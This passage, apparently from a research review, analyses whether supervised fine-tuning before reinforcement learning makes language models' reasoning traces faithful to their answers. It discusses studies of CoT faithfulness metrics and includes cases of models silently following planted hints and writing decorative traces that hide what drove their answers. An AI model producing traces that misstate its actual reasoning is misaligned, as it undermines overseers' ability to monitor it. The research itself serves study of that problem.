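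The slope of $J$ in $L$ is $g - d$, so RL increases reliance on the trace when the trace is the more accurate route to the answer and decreases it otherwise. The slope of $J$ in $g$ is $L$, so the pressure to write better traces is proportional to how often the answer comes from one. This pressure is zero when $L = 0$, which is the earlier zero-gradient result.

| Situation | $g$ | $d$ | Slope in $L$ | Effect of RL on reliance |
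|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | Lowers it |
| After SFT on good traces | 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.3 | Raises it |
| After SFT, with a planted hint that is right 95% of the time | 0.6 | 0.95 | −0.35 | Lowers it |

A cold start can therefore reverse the effect of the same reward. It can do this just by making the traces worth relying on, provided the model already relies on them to some extent. The reversal doesn't happen in the last row, where SFT improves the traces by the same amount but copying the hint works even better, so RL moves the model away from using the traces.

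The signs in the table do not determine where training ends, because $g$ and $d$ also change. The slope in $d$ is $1 - L$. If $L$ is 0.5, both accuracies have a slope of 0.5, steeper than the 0.2 slope pushing reliance down in the first row. On a task that the model can learn to answer directly, $d$ rises along with $g$, and $g$ may never exceed it. On a task that the model cannot learn to answer directly, $d$ stays near 0.3, and $g$ may pass it while $L$ is still well above zero. RL would then increase reliance on the trace without any SFT. How fast each quantity changes depends on the network, which the toy model does not specify.

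The hinted-arithmetic experiment by Jia and colleagues resembles the last row. They trained a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model with an ordinary outcome reward. Its accuracy levelled off near 75%, the share of hints that were right, and it followed wrong hints more and more often, while its traces seldom contained the hinted number. They then altered the hint in either the prompt or the trace and measured how much the answer changed. As training went on, the answer became more sensitive to the prompt than to the trace. The experiment confirms that a model can learn to rely on an accurate shortcut during RL, but it had no cold start, so it doesn't test whether SFT could have prevented this.

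### Theories of imitation followed by RL

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) analyses a task with the same two routes. The model sees a string of +1s and −1s and has to give their product, called the parity. A few training examples are long because they show the running products, the last of which is the answer. For +1, −1, −1, +1, these are +1, −1, +1 and +1. The other examples give only the answer. Each running product is easy to compute from the one before it, but the parity of 50 numbers is very hard to learn to compute in one step. After training on a mixture in which a share $p$ of the examples are long, the model writes a long, correct solution with probability $p$ and otherwise guesses, with a 50% chance of being right.

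Suppose RL consists of keeping the correct outputs and imitating them. All the long outputs survive and half the short ones do, so the long share becomes

$$p \;\to\; \frac{p}{p + (1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

The share of long solutions rises from 5% to about 10%, 17%, 30% and 46% over four rounds. Once it passes one third, choosing the most probable token each time produces the long solution, and the model gets every answer right. If $g$ and $d$ stay fixed, this kind of training also multiplies the toy model's odds of using the trace, $L/(1-L)$, by $g/d$ in every round. In the parity task, $g/d$ is 2. Starting from $L = 0.5$, five rounds would bring reliance on the trace to 0.4% for the first row of the table, 97% for the second and 9% for the third.

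The experiments are consistent with this account. When the team started RL too early in next-token training, responses grew longer but accuracy did not always improve, so length alone is poor evidence that imitation has taught the procedure. The team also fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on grade-school mathematics problems, only 5% of which included the reasoning. RL then quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model fine-tuned with all the reasoning. Its responses lengthened and at first resembled the rare worked examples, but were qualitatively different by the end of RL.

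However, the theorem does not fully resolve the question of faithfulness. Its reward checks the entire chain of running products, not just the final answer. Most of the experiments that rewarded only the final answer also succeeded, but the proof does not cover them. The proof also assumes that every long example is correct. Direct answering on this task never does better than chance, so the theorem does not address models that have a good shortcut available.

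Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, allow for any number of routes. In their theory a model chooses a reasoning pattern $r$ and then answers, and each pattern has a fixed success rate $s(r)$. With a penalty of weight $\beta$ for drifting from the starting model, the best policy chooses patterns in the proportions

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(r \mid q) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{start}}(r \mid q)\,\exp\big(s(r)/\beta\big)$$

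If the success rate is 0.6 with the trace and 0.3 for direct answering, and $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of using the trace grow about 20-fold, so a model that starts out using it in 5% of answers ends up using it in 51%. Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as a typical $\beta$. At that value, the best pattern takes over almost entirely, however rare it is at the start, as long as it is present.

The starting point would then affect only how long this takes, but that can be very long. RL converges quickly if the model's overall accuracy already exceeds the success rate of every pattern except the best. This condition always holds with two patterns but may not with three. Suppose a model writes a good trace 5% of the time (success rate 0.6), a botched one 25% of the time (0.1), and answers directly in the other 70% of cases (0.3). Its overall accuracy is 0.265. Direct answering has a higher success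 rate than that, so RL initially makes it more common along with the good traces. Chen and colleagues prove that the delay before the best pattern dominates can grow faster than exponentially as its starting share shrinks relative to the others. SFT shortens the delay by moving the shares towards those in the fine-tuning data.

The theory thus supports only the part of the toy model about $L$. It assumes a fixed success rate, which means that $g$ never improves. In the experiments, success rates often did stay fairly stable while the mix of patterns shifted. But language models identified many of these patterns by reading the responses, and the presence of a pattern in the text is weak evidence that the answer depended on it.

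### Useful traces from outcome rewards alone

A cold start is not always necessary. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study a model that is given the links of two separate chains and a starting point on one of them, and must name the end of that chain. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no Transformer of fixed depth can do this reliably in one step. They prove that an outcome reward nevertheless leads a simple one-layer model to follow the chain link by link, although slower, less direct routes could earn nearly the same reward.

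The proof requires that the untrained model already moves forwards slightly more often than backwards, and that the training data includes easy examples that start near the end. Without easy examples, the model's behaviour barely changes, even when training time grows exponentially with the length of the chain. The reason is similar to the one behind the zero-gradient result. On a long chain, a wandering model almost certainly makes a long jump, and a model that does so is equally likely to finish at either end. Nearly every early step therefore leads to the same 50% chance of success.

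The same team trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of equations with no SFT on the task. Training only on the hardest problems gave 52.9% accuracy on those problems, while training on a mixture of difficulties gave 96.2%. On a version where the equations formed a single chain, a language model classified 98 of 100 correct solutions as following the expected step-by-step method. These results weaken the claim that RL needs a cold start, but they fit the broader claim that the starting point shapes what RL does. The model needs some initial competence, whether from pretraining, easy examples or SFT, and on this task answering directly could not match working step by step. The theorem covers a synthetic task and a very small model.

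*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) uses a symbol-rewriting puzzle in which a program can check every step. The experiments varied how the model first learned the puzzle's reduction steps. When those steps appeared in chains during pretraining, RL later combined them into valid shortcuts. When they were about as frequent but appeared more often in isolation, RL mostly failed to do so. This is good evidence that the organisation of the early examples matters as well as their number, though the examples were pretraining data rather than cold-start fine-tuning data.

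### The argument that imitation teaches only appearance

SFT trains a student model on another model's text but not on the computation behind it. Because the loss depends only on matching the words, a student can imitate a faithful trace without learning to reason that way. Some cold starts use edited or staged traces, which no model wrote in that form while solving the problem.

The toy model strengthens the objection. Suppose SFT teaches a student to write excellent derivations while it goes on answering directly. A reader, or another model, could get the right answer from those derivations 60% of the time, but $L$ is near zero. RL then gives the traces almost no signal, so it neither improves them nor pushes them to get worse. The polished style may well last through training, and readers would think the cold start had worked.

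Abdulsalam and colleagues observed imitation copying steps that did no useful work. They compared GRPO with a method that keeps a model's successful outputs and imitates them in full. Imitation copied the invalid steps that happened to occur in successful outputs, and such steps remained common throughout training. GRPO also compares successes with failures. If a step occurs in $k^+$ of $n$ successful outputs and in $k^-$ of the $G - n$ failed ones, the push on that step is proportional to

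$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

Suppose 4 of 16 outputs succeed, and an invalid step occurs in 2 of those 4 and in 9 of the 12 failures. GRPO's push on the step is its rate in successes minus its rate in failures, 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so GRPO makes the step rarer. Imitating the successful outputs instead trains the model on the step in half of its examples. A decorative step that is equally common in successes and failures gets no push from GRPO, but imitation still copies it. However, the model in this experiment imitated its own outputs, and an invalid step isn't necessarily an unfaithful one.

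A model that learned its reasoning from another model's text can be unfaithful. In the hint comparison by Jia and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, which was fine-tuned on R1's traces, disclosed the hint only 54.3% of the time. Qwen3-8B disclosed it 89.4% of the time, but the models differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to SFT.

The best reply is that a student can use a trace without inheriting the teacher's computation, because each token it writes becomes input for computing the next one. In the parity task, predicting the next running product requires calculating it, so a student that imitates the text reliably on new inputs has learned the procedure. This reply is convincing when each step follows from the preceding text by a small, learnable move. It is much weaker for traces that skip the hard part, state a conclusion before justifying it, or include staged doubt. Even where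 the reply is convincing, it shows only that the answer can depend on the trace, not that the trace states what influenced the answer.

### Predictions that separate the two views

The two views disagree about measurable things, provided that experimenters compare models with and without a cold start after the same RL.

| Test | If SFT gives RL a trace worth using | If SFT teaches only appearance |
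|---|---|---|
| Insert an error into the trace | The answer follows the error more often than without SFT | The answer rarely changes |
| Swap the trace for filler of equal length | Accuracy falls towards that of direct answering | Accuracy holds, or any passage in the right format restores it |
| Track CIR and SR during RL | Both rise, where the trace is more accurate than direct answering | SR is high from the start and CIR stays low |
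| Train a matching model to answer directly | It ends up less accurate | It ends up about equally accurate |
| Fine-tune on wrong or shuffled traces in the same style | The benefit mostly disappears | The benefit mostly remains |
| Compare tasks with and without an easy shortcut | Reliance grows only where the shortcut is poor | Traces look equally good on both, and reliance is low on both |

The last two rows are easy to misread. If training on corrupted traces still helps, that is evidence that the benefit doesn't come from the traces' content. It doesn't prove that the traces have no effect on the answer, because corrupted traces can still teach a model to spend more tokens before answering. In the shortcut comparison, low reliance on the chain of thought in the task with a good shortcut is consistent with both views, so only results from the other task can distinguish them.

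Some common findings fit either view. A cold start that raises final accuracy could have taught the task itself, which would also improve direct answering. To guard against this, Yu and colleagues left the final answers out of their fine-tuning examples, so the SFT loss never directly trained the step from trace to answer. Both views also predict higher judged consistency and the correlation that Yu and colleagues report across tasks between CIR and SR before and after RL. The correlation could arise because tasks differ in how much written reasoning helps. Varying the cold start while holding the task fixed rules out that explanation.

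## Experiments that vary the number of reasoning traces before reinforcement learning

In a study presented at ICML 2026, Yu and colleagues held the task fixed and varied the cold start, giving a small model 0, 2, 8, 64 or 512 reasoning traces to imitate before the same RL training. This is the most direct test so far of whether a cold start makes a model's later traces matter to its answers. However, the cold-start experiments cover only eight kinds of puzzle, which the researchers chose because RL alone had left the traces nearly useless there.

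### Reinforcement learning without a cold start

The main experiments use Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to follow instructions but not to write a reasoning trace before its answer. Yu and colleagues picked 40 puzzle tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of over 100 tasks with rule-based grading. They chose tasks on which the model had some success but room to improve, and preferred tasks with many possible answers over yes-or-no questions. For each task they ran GRPO on 20,000 questions in batches of 128, with eight attempts per question and up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

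CIR, which measures how much the answer's probability depends on the trace, fell on 19 of the 40 tasks. SR, which checks whether a verifier reaches the same answer from the trace with and without the question, fell on 17. RL alone therefore had no consistent effect on either score. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1.

Some of the resulting traces are almost empty. On a tsumego problem, a Go puzzle about capturing stones, the model wrote only that "Black should play a move that maximizes their capturing potential". On a 4×4 sudoku, it wrote only that it would deduce the missing numbers from the rules. RL can still raise accuracy on tasks like these. When Yu and colleagues trained the same model to answer immediately, it did about as well on the low-scoring tasks as the model that wrote traces.

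They take a CIR near zero to mean that the model had settled on its answer before it began the trace. The sudoku trace fits this reading, but a low CIR can also come from a model that is unsure of its answer. CIR tracks the probability of the answer the model gave. If that probability is low even after the full trace, cutting the trace can't lower it much further. The largest possible score for a trace occurs when the answer has no probability at all until the end:

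$$\text{CIR} \le \text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(0)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

With natural logarithms, this limit is 0.12 if the final probability $p_T$ is 0.3, 0.27 if it is 0.6, and 0.53 if it is 0.9. A model that guesses among several options after reading its whole trace will score low even if the trace narrowed the options down. The limit probably doesn't explain why CIR fell during training, because RL usually makes a model more certain of its answers, which raises the limit, but it makes comparisons between tasks harder to interpret.

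The change in traces also depended on how much the model learned. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. Across all tasks, the change in accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the change in SR and 0.17 with the change in CIR, the latter too small to distinguish from zero. (A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated.) Larger accuracy gains therefore tended to come with traces that a verifier could follow more easily, but the model did not necessarily rely on those traces more.

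Results in competition mathematics differed from those on most of the puzzles. On the hardest level of MATH, a standard set of competition problems, RL alone raised CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, SR from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 0.11 to 0.56. The accuracy gain is 45 points, so the 50-point threshold describes the puzzle results but isn't a general rule. Yu and colleagues suggest that RL improves traces when a task requires better intermediate reasoning. This explanation is sensible, but one mathematics dataset is a weak test of it. The results also make the case for a cold start weakest in mathematics, where developers use cold starts most. Higher scores don't guarantee valid steps, since the trace in which the model found a square's area by inventing a triangle comes from this run.

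### Did the starting point predict the result?

Tasks that started with high scores tended to end with high scores. The rank correlation between initial and final scores was 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR. Yu and colleagues infer that the initial traces "need to be causally important" for RL to produce causally important ones. A correlation of 0.40 is too weak to support "need", and elsewhere they write only that tasks with low starting scores rarely improve. The correlation could also just reflect differences between the tasks.

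Lu et al. found a similar pattern in accuracy in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*. They trained models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on questions about probabilities in causal systems. RLVR improved the models' strategy and reduced errors in their intermediate calculations, but only when a model was already competent enough. This supports the idea that RL builds on existing skill, but it does not show whether the answers came to depend on the written calculations.

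*Correlation or Causation* (2025), an earlier paper, is more favourable to RL alone. It found that the causal structure of models' reasoning moved steadily closer to the ideal during RLVR training, while distilled models, which learn by imitating another model's traces, kept the flaws. This is some evidence against the view that imitation supplies what RL lacks, but distilled models typically get no RL after the imitation stage, so the comparison doesn't test the two methods in sequence. The results on MATH also show that RL alone can make traces matter on some tasks, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

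### Adding reasoning traces

Yu and colleagues suspected that the model rarely wrote a useful trace on the worst tasks, so RL had little to reinforce. To test this indirectly, they showed the model some useful traces before RL. They chose eight tasks with final CIR and SR near zero. Two involve transforming grids of numbers, one asks for the distance from each cell of a grid to the nearest zero, and two involve binary or hexadecimal arithmetic. The other three are the small sudoku, the tsumego problems, and futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs between cells.

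Yu and colleagues generated the traces with o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They asked it for clear intermediate steps from which "another student can learn how to solve this task" and for reasoning that a verifier could follow to the same answer. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on the traces without the separate answer that followed each one, because they wanted to teach a way of reasoning about the task rather than the task itself. Even the largest set, 512 traces, was small compared with the 20,000 questions in an RL run.

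The curves averaged over the eight tasks ended at roughly these values:

| Traces used in SFT | CIR after RL | SR after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Without SFT, both scores fell during RL, CIR from about 0.1 and SR from about 0.2. With SFT, both rose. Accuracy levelled off near 0.3 without traces, while the runs with larger sets of traces kept improving and finished between roughly 0.5 and 0.63.

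The direction of the curves matters more than their final height. CIR rose along with SR, as the toy model predicts when SFT makes the trace the better route to the answer. If SFT had taught only the appearance of reasoning, SR should have been high from the start while CIR stayed low. The result is also evidence that RL need not undo the effects of a cold start, at least over the roughly 156 batches in these runs, though developers may train for much longer.

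The smallest sets, with only two worked solutions, were enough to keep SR from collapsing. Two examples can hardly teach a model to solve Go problems or do hexadecimal arithmetic. More likely, the model could already write out each intermediate result but seldom did, and the examples led it to do so more often. If so, a prompt that asked for intermediate results might have had a similar effect. The RL prompt only told the model to think first and marked where the reasoning should go, and Yu and colleagues did not test a more detailed one.

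This also makes it harder to separate teaching reasoning from teaching its appearance. Writing out an intermediate matrix is a habit of style, but the model can use the matrix to compute the next step. Writing "let me double-check" and then moving on gives it nothing comparable to use. Whether imitating a style improves faithfulness may therefore depend on which parts of the style the student learns.

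### A matrix puzzle before and after

One of the eight tasks gives the model a grid of numbers and a list of operations to apply in order. After RL alone, the model's trace for one such puzzle restated the operations, including removing the third column, replacing the 8s with 6s, removing the second row and several reflections. The model never wrote out a grid at any step. A verifier without the question couldn't begin to work out the answer, because the trace doesn't contain the original grid.

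After SFT on 64 traces and then RL, the model wrote a trace for a different matrix puzzle that starts by copying out the matrix. It notes that the first operation changes nothing, reverses each row, and keeps only the second and third columns:

$$\begin{pmatrix}8&5&5\\7&6&4\end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix}5&5&8\\4&6&7\end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix}5&8\\6&7\end{pmatrix}$$

Anyone can check these steps without the original question. The trace's last line appears to give the top row as 5 5 instead of 5 8, which may be a transcription error. If the model wrote it, this showcase example of a better trace ends with a mistake that doesn't follow from the previous step.

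The pair illustrates why SR rose so sharply. After SFT, the model copies the puzzle's numbers into its trace, and a verifier needs those numbers to work from the trace alone. Copying them makes the derivation more complete, but part of the gain in SR could come from restating the question. Yu and colleagues checked for this with a stricter measure, SR−, in their experiments with added rewards for CIR and SR, but they report no SR− scores for the cold-start runs.

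### Does the content of the traces explain the gains?

The SR result is weaker evidence than it looks. o3-mini was prompted to write traces from which a verifier could deduce the answer, which is nearly the definition of SR. A student that imitates such traces should score well on SR even if it ignores its own traces when it answers. The teacher and the verifier also come from the same company, so the verifier may be especially good at following solutions written in the teacher's style.

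CIR is harder to dismiss, because nothing in the prompt asked for traces that the student would depend on. It still has some weaknesses here:

- A model can raise CIR by writing a guess at the end of its trace and copying it into the answer. Leaving the answers out of the SFT data doesn't prevent this, since a worked solution usually ends by stating its result.
- CIR has a higher limit when the model is more certain of its answers. A trace cannot score 0.4 if the final probability is 0.6, so the models that reached 0.4 were confident as well as dependent on their traces.
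- After SFT the model has learned to complete a worked solution before it answers. Stopping it halfway through a step and demanding an answer is an unfamiliar situation, and it may answer badly partly for that reason.

The accuracy figures help with the first of these. Guessing at the end of a trace would raise CIR but wouldn't make the answers more accurate, and accuracy rose by 0.2 or more. Training the model to answer directly probably wouldn't have done as well. On tasks where the reasoning model ended with low scores, the direct-answering model finished about 0.05 ahead of it. If the same margin holds for these eight tasks, direct answering would reach roughly 0.35, well below the 0.5 to 0.63 that followed SFT on the larger sets. So the written work probably helped the model reach answers it couldn't reach directly.

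The same accuracy gain complicates the comparison, because SFT may have taught the model something about the tasks themselves. The trace in the matrix example includes the final matrix, so training on the trace also teaches the model to produce the answer, even without a separate answer field. Yu and colleagues could have checked this by training the post-SFT model to answer immediately. If its accuracy also reached 0.6, the traces would have worked mainly as extra training data about matrices and sudoku. The high CIR makes this unlikely to be the full explanation, because a model that could answer without its trace should do so when the trace is cut short.

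Trace length is another possible explanation. Traces that work through a puzzle are longer than traces that state a plan, and in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, length correlated with both SR (0.59) and CIR. Longer traces don't automatically raise CIR. It averages over the cutting points, so doubling a trace's length leaves the score unchanged if the answer becomes likely at the same relative point. But a longer trace gives the model more computation before it answers, which could help regardless of what the words mean.

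None of the runs included an obvious control, which is to fine-tune on traces of the same length and layout but with the content scrambled or matched to the wrong puzzles. The experiment therefore supports the claim that SFT on these traces changed what RL did, but it doesn't identify which property of the traces was responsible. Yu and colleagues also didn't insert errors into the new traces to see whether the answers followed them, which would have been a better test of whether the answers depended on the traces than cutting the traces short.

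Yu and colleagues also report no repeat runs for the cold-start experiment, though they do for one of their reward experiments. They chose the eight tasks because those tasks scored low after RL. If the curves for zero traces come from those same runs, some of the gap is luck, since a second run would probably have scored a little higher. Neither problem is likely to explain the rise in CIR from 0.05 to 0.4, which is an average over eight tasks and grows with the number of traces. Smaller differences, such as the one in SR between 64 and 512 traces, could well be noise.

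The results also don't show whether hidden influences on an answer would be disclosed in the trace, because the puzzles contained no planted cues. A sound derivation is probably close to everything that matters on a puzzle with a single correct answer and no shortcut, but it might not be in a more realistic setting.

### Other models

The appendices repeat the RL-only experiment with three more models. Qwen2.5-1.5B ended with low CIR and SR on most tasks. Qwen2.5-7B still had a CIR near zero on some tasks, but its SR generally improved and ended high on more tasks. Llama 3.2-3B also ended with low scores on many tasks. Yu and colleagues tried DrGRPO, a variant of the RL algorithm, on five tasks, and it made little difference.

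One geometry example from these appendices shows how a trace can lose content during training. The problem is to find the orthocenter of a triangle, the point where its three altitudes meet. Before RL, the model explained what an altitude is and said it needed to find the point where the altitudes intersect. After RL, it wrote only "Use the formula for the orthocenter" and named the three corners. The appendix attributes the example to Qwen2.5-3B, but that model improved on the same task in the main results, so the example probably comes from one of the other models.

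The cold-start experiment has only one replication, in Qwen2.5-1.5B. With 8 or 64 traces, both CIR and SR rose above the scores of the run without SFT, and RL largely preserved or increased the gains. Yu and colleagues didn't repeat it with the 7B model because that model already did well on the tasks, which left less room for improvement. This was reasonable on a limited budget, but it leaves out the most informative case. The 7B model is the one most likely to reach the answer well without its trace, which is when it is hardest for a cold start to make the trace faithful. The finding so far covers two sizes of one model family, on eight tasks chosen from the results of one of them.

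### A warm start that trained only the answers

A second experiment trained the opposite half of each example. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, studied RL for questions that no program can grade, such as requests for a mathematical proof. They replaced the checker with a reward computed from a reference answer. If $q$ is the question, $t$ the trace and $a^{*}$ the reference answer, the reward is

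$$R = \log \pi(a^{*} \mid q, t)$$

so a trace earns more if it makes the reference answer more probable.

On proofs, Llama 3.2-3B's average trace shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including the formatting. Its perplexity on the reference proofs, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, fell from 3.62 to 3.04, exactly the same as that of a model trained by SFT to write the proof without a trace. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model showed the same pattern, with its traces falling from 226 tokens to 5.

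On the short-answer problems in MATH, however, Llama's traces shortened at first under the same reward but recovered to about 299 tokens. The model also predicted the answers better than the version without traces, with a perplexity of 2.21 against 2.63. Traces persisted where they improved the answer and disappeared otherwise, as the toy model would predict.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues noticed that at the start of training, the reference proof was more probable straight after the question than after a trace, because the model wasn't used to writing proofs with a trace in between. They tried to correct this with what they call a warm start. They had the Llama model write traces for the questions, then fine-tuned it to produce the reference proof after the question and the trace. They kept the traces fixed and computed the loss only on the proof. Then they ran RL on the fine-tuned model.

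The warm start only partly prevented the collapse. Traces still became much shorter, but settled at 100 to 200 tokens instead of about 5. The model predicted the proofs about as well as the version without traces, and never clearly better. Kwiatkowski and colleagues had also tried rewarding longer traces and penalising drift from the original model. Those methods also kept the traces long, but made the predictions worse.

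A model may therefore keep producing traces after RL even if they aren't useful to it. Here the warm start removed a reason to drop the traces but did not make them more helpful. Measuring only trace length would have made the warm start look like a partial success. The longer, more detailed traces in the puzzle experiment likewise don't show on their own that the model was using them, but the gains in accuracy and CIR are additional evidence that it was.

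The two experiments are consistent with the idea that a cold start works by improving the traces themselves. The traces came to matter when Yu and colleagues trained a model on good traces without the answers, but not when Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained theirs on answers and did not replace its own mediocre traces with better ones. This contrast is easy to overread, because the experiments also differ in the reward, the type of task and the base model, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured neither CIR nor SR. They also point out that an earlier study by Tang and colleagues, with a related reward and about ten times as much training, eventually beat SFT on long answers. Fine-tuning on worked-out proof plans before applying the likelihood reward would be a closer comparison, but Kwiatkowski and colleagues did not try it.

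## Experiments that compare reasoning traces with other training targets

In April 2026, Rahman and colleagues compared training targets more directly than the puzzle and proof experiments allow. They fine-tuned two copies of one model on the same mathematics problems, one with long reasoning traces and one without, and then gave both the same RL. They measured accuracy on new problems and had a language model rate whether the reasoning supported the answer. They did not cut or corrupt any traces.

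### Long traces and short solutions in mathematics

Rahman and colleagues wanted to know when RL still works if the supervision is poor. They tried three kinds of poor supervision:

- **Scarce data.** The model trains on only eight problems, each repeated eight times to fill a batch of 64.
- **Noisy rewards.** For 70% of the problems, the team replaces the reference answer with the wrong answer that the model itself gives most often.
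- **Majority vote.** There are no reference answers. A response earns a reward if it agrees with the most common of 16 answers from the same model.

Llama models did badly. On the eight problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1% of its highest training reward after 55 steps, by which point it had gained 10.8 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is half the size but was pretrained on far more mathematics, took 302 steps to get that close to its own highest reward and gained 29.7 points. Llama's reasoning also supported its correct answers much less often, and Rahman and colleagues conclude that it was memorising answers.

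The toy model of two routes to an answer gives a plausible reason. With eight problems, a model can approach perfect accuracy by memorising the answers and giving them directly. If reasoning in the trace works poorly at the start, RL favours memorising. A model that already reasons well can get most of its reward by reasoning in the trace before it has memorised many answers.

To test whether earlier training could fix this, the team trained new versions of the base Llama-3.2-3B model. Half of them first got continued pretraining on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical documents. Within each half, the team then used SFT to teach one group to write a long trace followed by a solution, and the other to write only the solution. Both groups trained on the same 43,500 problems from OpenThoughts, a public collection of reasoning traces. The team kept only problems whose traces ended in the correct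 answer and were shorter than 8,192 tokens. Meta's instruction-tuned Llama served as a reference.

| Training before RL | Gain from 8 examples | Gain from majority vote | Gain with 70% wrong labels | Judged consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned Llama | None | None | None | Below the best version |
| Solutions only | None | None | None | Lower than with traces |
| Traces | Modest | Modest | None | Higher than with solutions only |
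| Extra pretraining, solutions only | None | None | Modest | Lower than with traces |
| Extra pretraining, traces | Largest | Largest | Largest | Highest |

The paper plots the gains as curves, measured on problems outside the training set. Traces raised judged consistency the whole time the training reward was still climbing.

### Was the trace stage necessary?

Rahman and colleagues call SFT on traces "necessary but not sufficient". The "not sufficient" part is well supported, because without the extra pretraining, the trace-trained model gained nothing from RL with mostly wrong labels, and its other gains were modest.

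The claim that trace SFT is necessary holds only for substantial gains in this Llama model. The version with extra pretraining and solutions only still improved a little under noisy rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B learned from eight examples without any trace SFT from the team, so pretraining can evidently be enough.

SFT on traces also used more training tokens than SFT on solutions, roughly 1 billion compared with 0.27 billion. The paper treats these amounts as nearly equal because both are tiny next to the 52 billion tokens of extra pretraining. That is reasonable for the versions that had the extra pretraining, but among the versions without it, the trace version got almost four times as many SFT tokens and no other added training to make that difference small. Repeating the solutions until the token counts matched would have controlled for this and taken little compute.

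The proposed explanation is harder to accept than the result because the experiment changed several things at once. Rahman and colleagues argue that trace SFT makes reasoning more consistent with the answer, which delays memorisation and so lets the model generalise. But trace SFT also taught the model to write at greater length and probably taught it some mathematics, and either could have produced the same gains.

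Some of the team's other results also count against consistency as the explanation. When they trained models on science questions, nearly all the correct responses were consistent for every model, yet Llama still improved less than the Qwen models. On graph puzzles, Llama and Qwen had similar consistency, but Qwen gained 19.8 points on one of the two puzzles and Llama gained 1.8. The team therefore turned to a combined measure, which they call faithful diversity. They take only the consistent responses, sort them into $K$ groups by solution strategy, and compute

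$$D = \frac{e^{H} - 1}{K - 1}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of responses in group $i$, and $D$ is 0 if there is only one group. The model with the highest $D$ generalised best in all three domains, which the paper takes to mean that it was exploring the widest range of sound strategies. The formula doesn't measure range, though. Two strategies used equally often give $e^H = 2$ and $D = 1$. Eight strategies used equally often give $e^H = 8$, and $D$ is again 1. The score rewards an even spread over whatever strategies there are, and it is not obvious why an even spread should help a model generalise.

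### What the judge scored when there was no trace

The paper calls the solutions-only training "Non-Thinking SFT" and describes it at one point as training "on final answers alone". A reader would picture a model that writes 6√2 and stops. The printed training example is quite different. It asks for the limit of

$$\frac{\arcsin(3x)}{\sqrt{2+x}-\sqrt{2}}$$

as $x$ goes to 0. The solution notes that substituting 0 gives 0/0, rationalises the denominator, splits the limit into two parts worth 3 and 2√2, and multiplies them to get 6√2. That is a short reasoning trace by any ordinary standard. The trace version has the same solution with a long passage of exploratory thinking in front of it. The prompt used in RL also tells every model to reason step by step before answering.

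The judge could score the worked solutions because its instructions define reasoning as any part of the response that tries to justify or derive the result. A model that wrote only 6√2 would probably have scored 0, because the rubric puts unsupported guesses in the lowest category. In an experiment that compared traces with bare answers, trace SFT would therefore raise judged consistency almost by definition. The worked solutions mostly avoid that problem here.

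A trace-trained model writes a long exploration and then a tidy solution, but the judge gives one label to the whole response. This could bias the label in either direction. The response might earn full marks for its tidy solution even if the exploration failed, or it might lose marks because the exploration includes abandoned attempts and the rubric penalises an answer that contradicts earlier statements. Scoring the two parts separately would have shown which part the gain came from.

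The sample of eight training problems is also small. If all the responses to one problem change from consistent to inconsistent, the score moves by 12.5 percentage points. In the scarce-data setting, the model may be memorising these same eight problems, so judging them is a good way to detect memorisation but provides little evidence about traces on new questions.

The experiment therefore compares long exploratory traces with short worked solutions, and the short solutions did not help much. This is a little surprising, because a few worked solutions were enough to change what RL did in the dose experiment by Yu and colleagues. The rewards may explain the difference. Yu and colleagues graded every answer correctly, while Rahman and colleagues deliberately made the reward easy to satisfy without reasoning. Short solutions may be enough preparation for RL only when the reward is good, but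 nobody has tested this directly.

### Single moves and lines in chess

Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu compared a wider range of training targets in *Reasoning Through Chess* (ICML 2026). They chose chess because language models are bad at it and a chess engine can grade every move. Their starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed a legal move only 8% of the time.

Of the several SFT datasets tested, Best Move and Best Line produced the strongest players. Best Move trains the model to answer a board position with only the engine's preferred move, such as f4g2. Best Line trains it to answer with the next four to six moves, counting each side's moves separately, followed by the change in the position's evaluation, in hundredths of a pawn. An example answer is e8c8 f3d2 h5g6 d1e1 g6c2 d2c4, followed by −21.

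After SFT, the models went through RL on four tasks: proposing a move, picking the best of five moves, picking the worst of five, and listing the legal moves of one piece. They wrote out their reasoning before answering. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, then rated 400 traces from each model from 1 to 10 for effectiveness, efficiency and faithfulness, which the paper uses to mean how well the trace fits the chosen move. Trace quality here is the average of the three ratings, taken from the paper's appendix. Move rank is 1 for the legal move the engine rates highest and 0 for the one it rates lowest.

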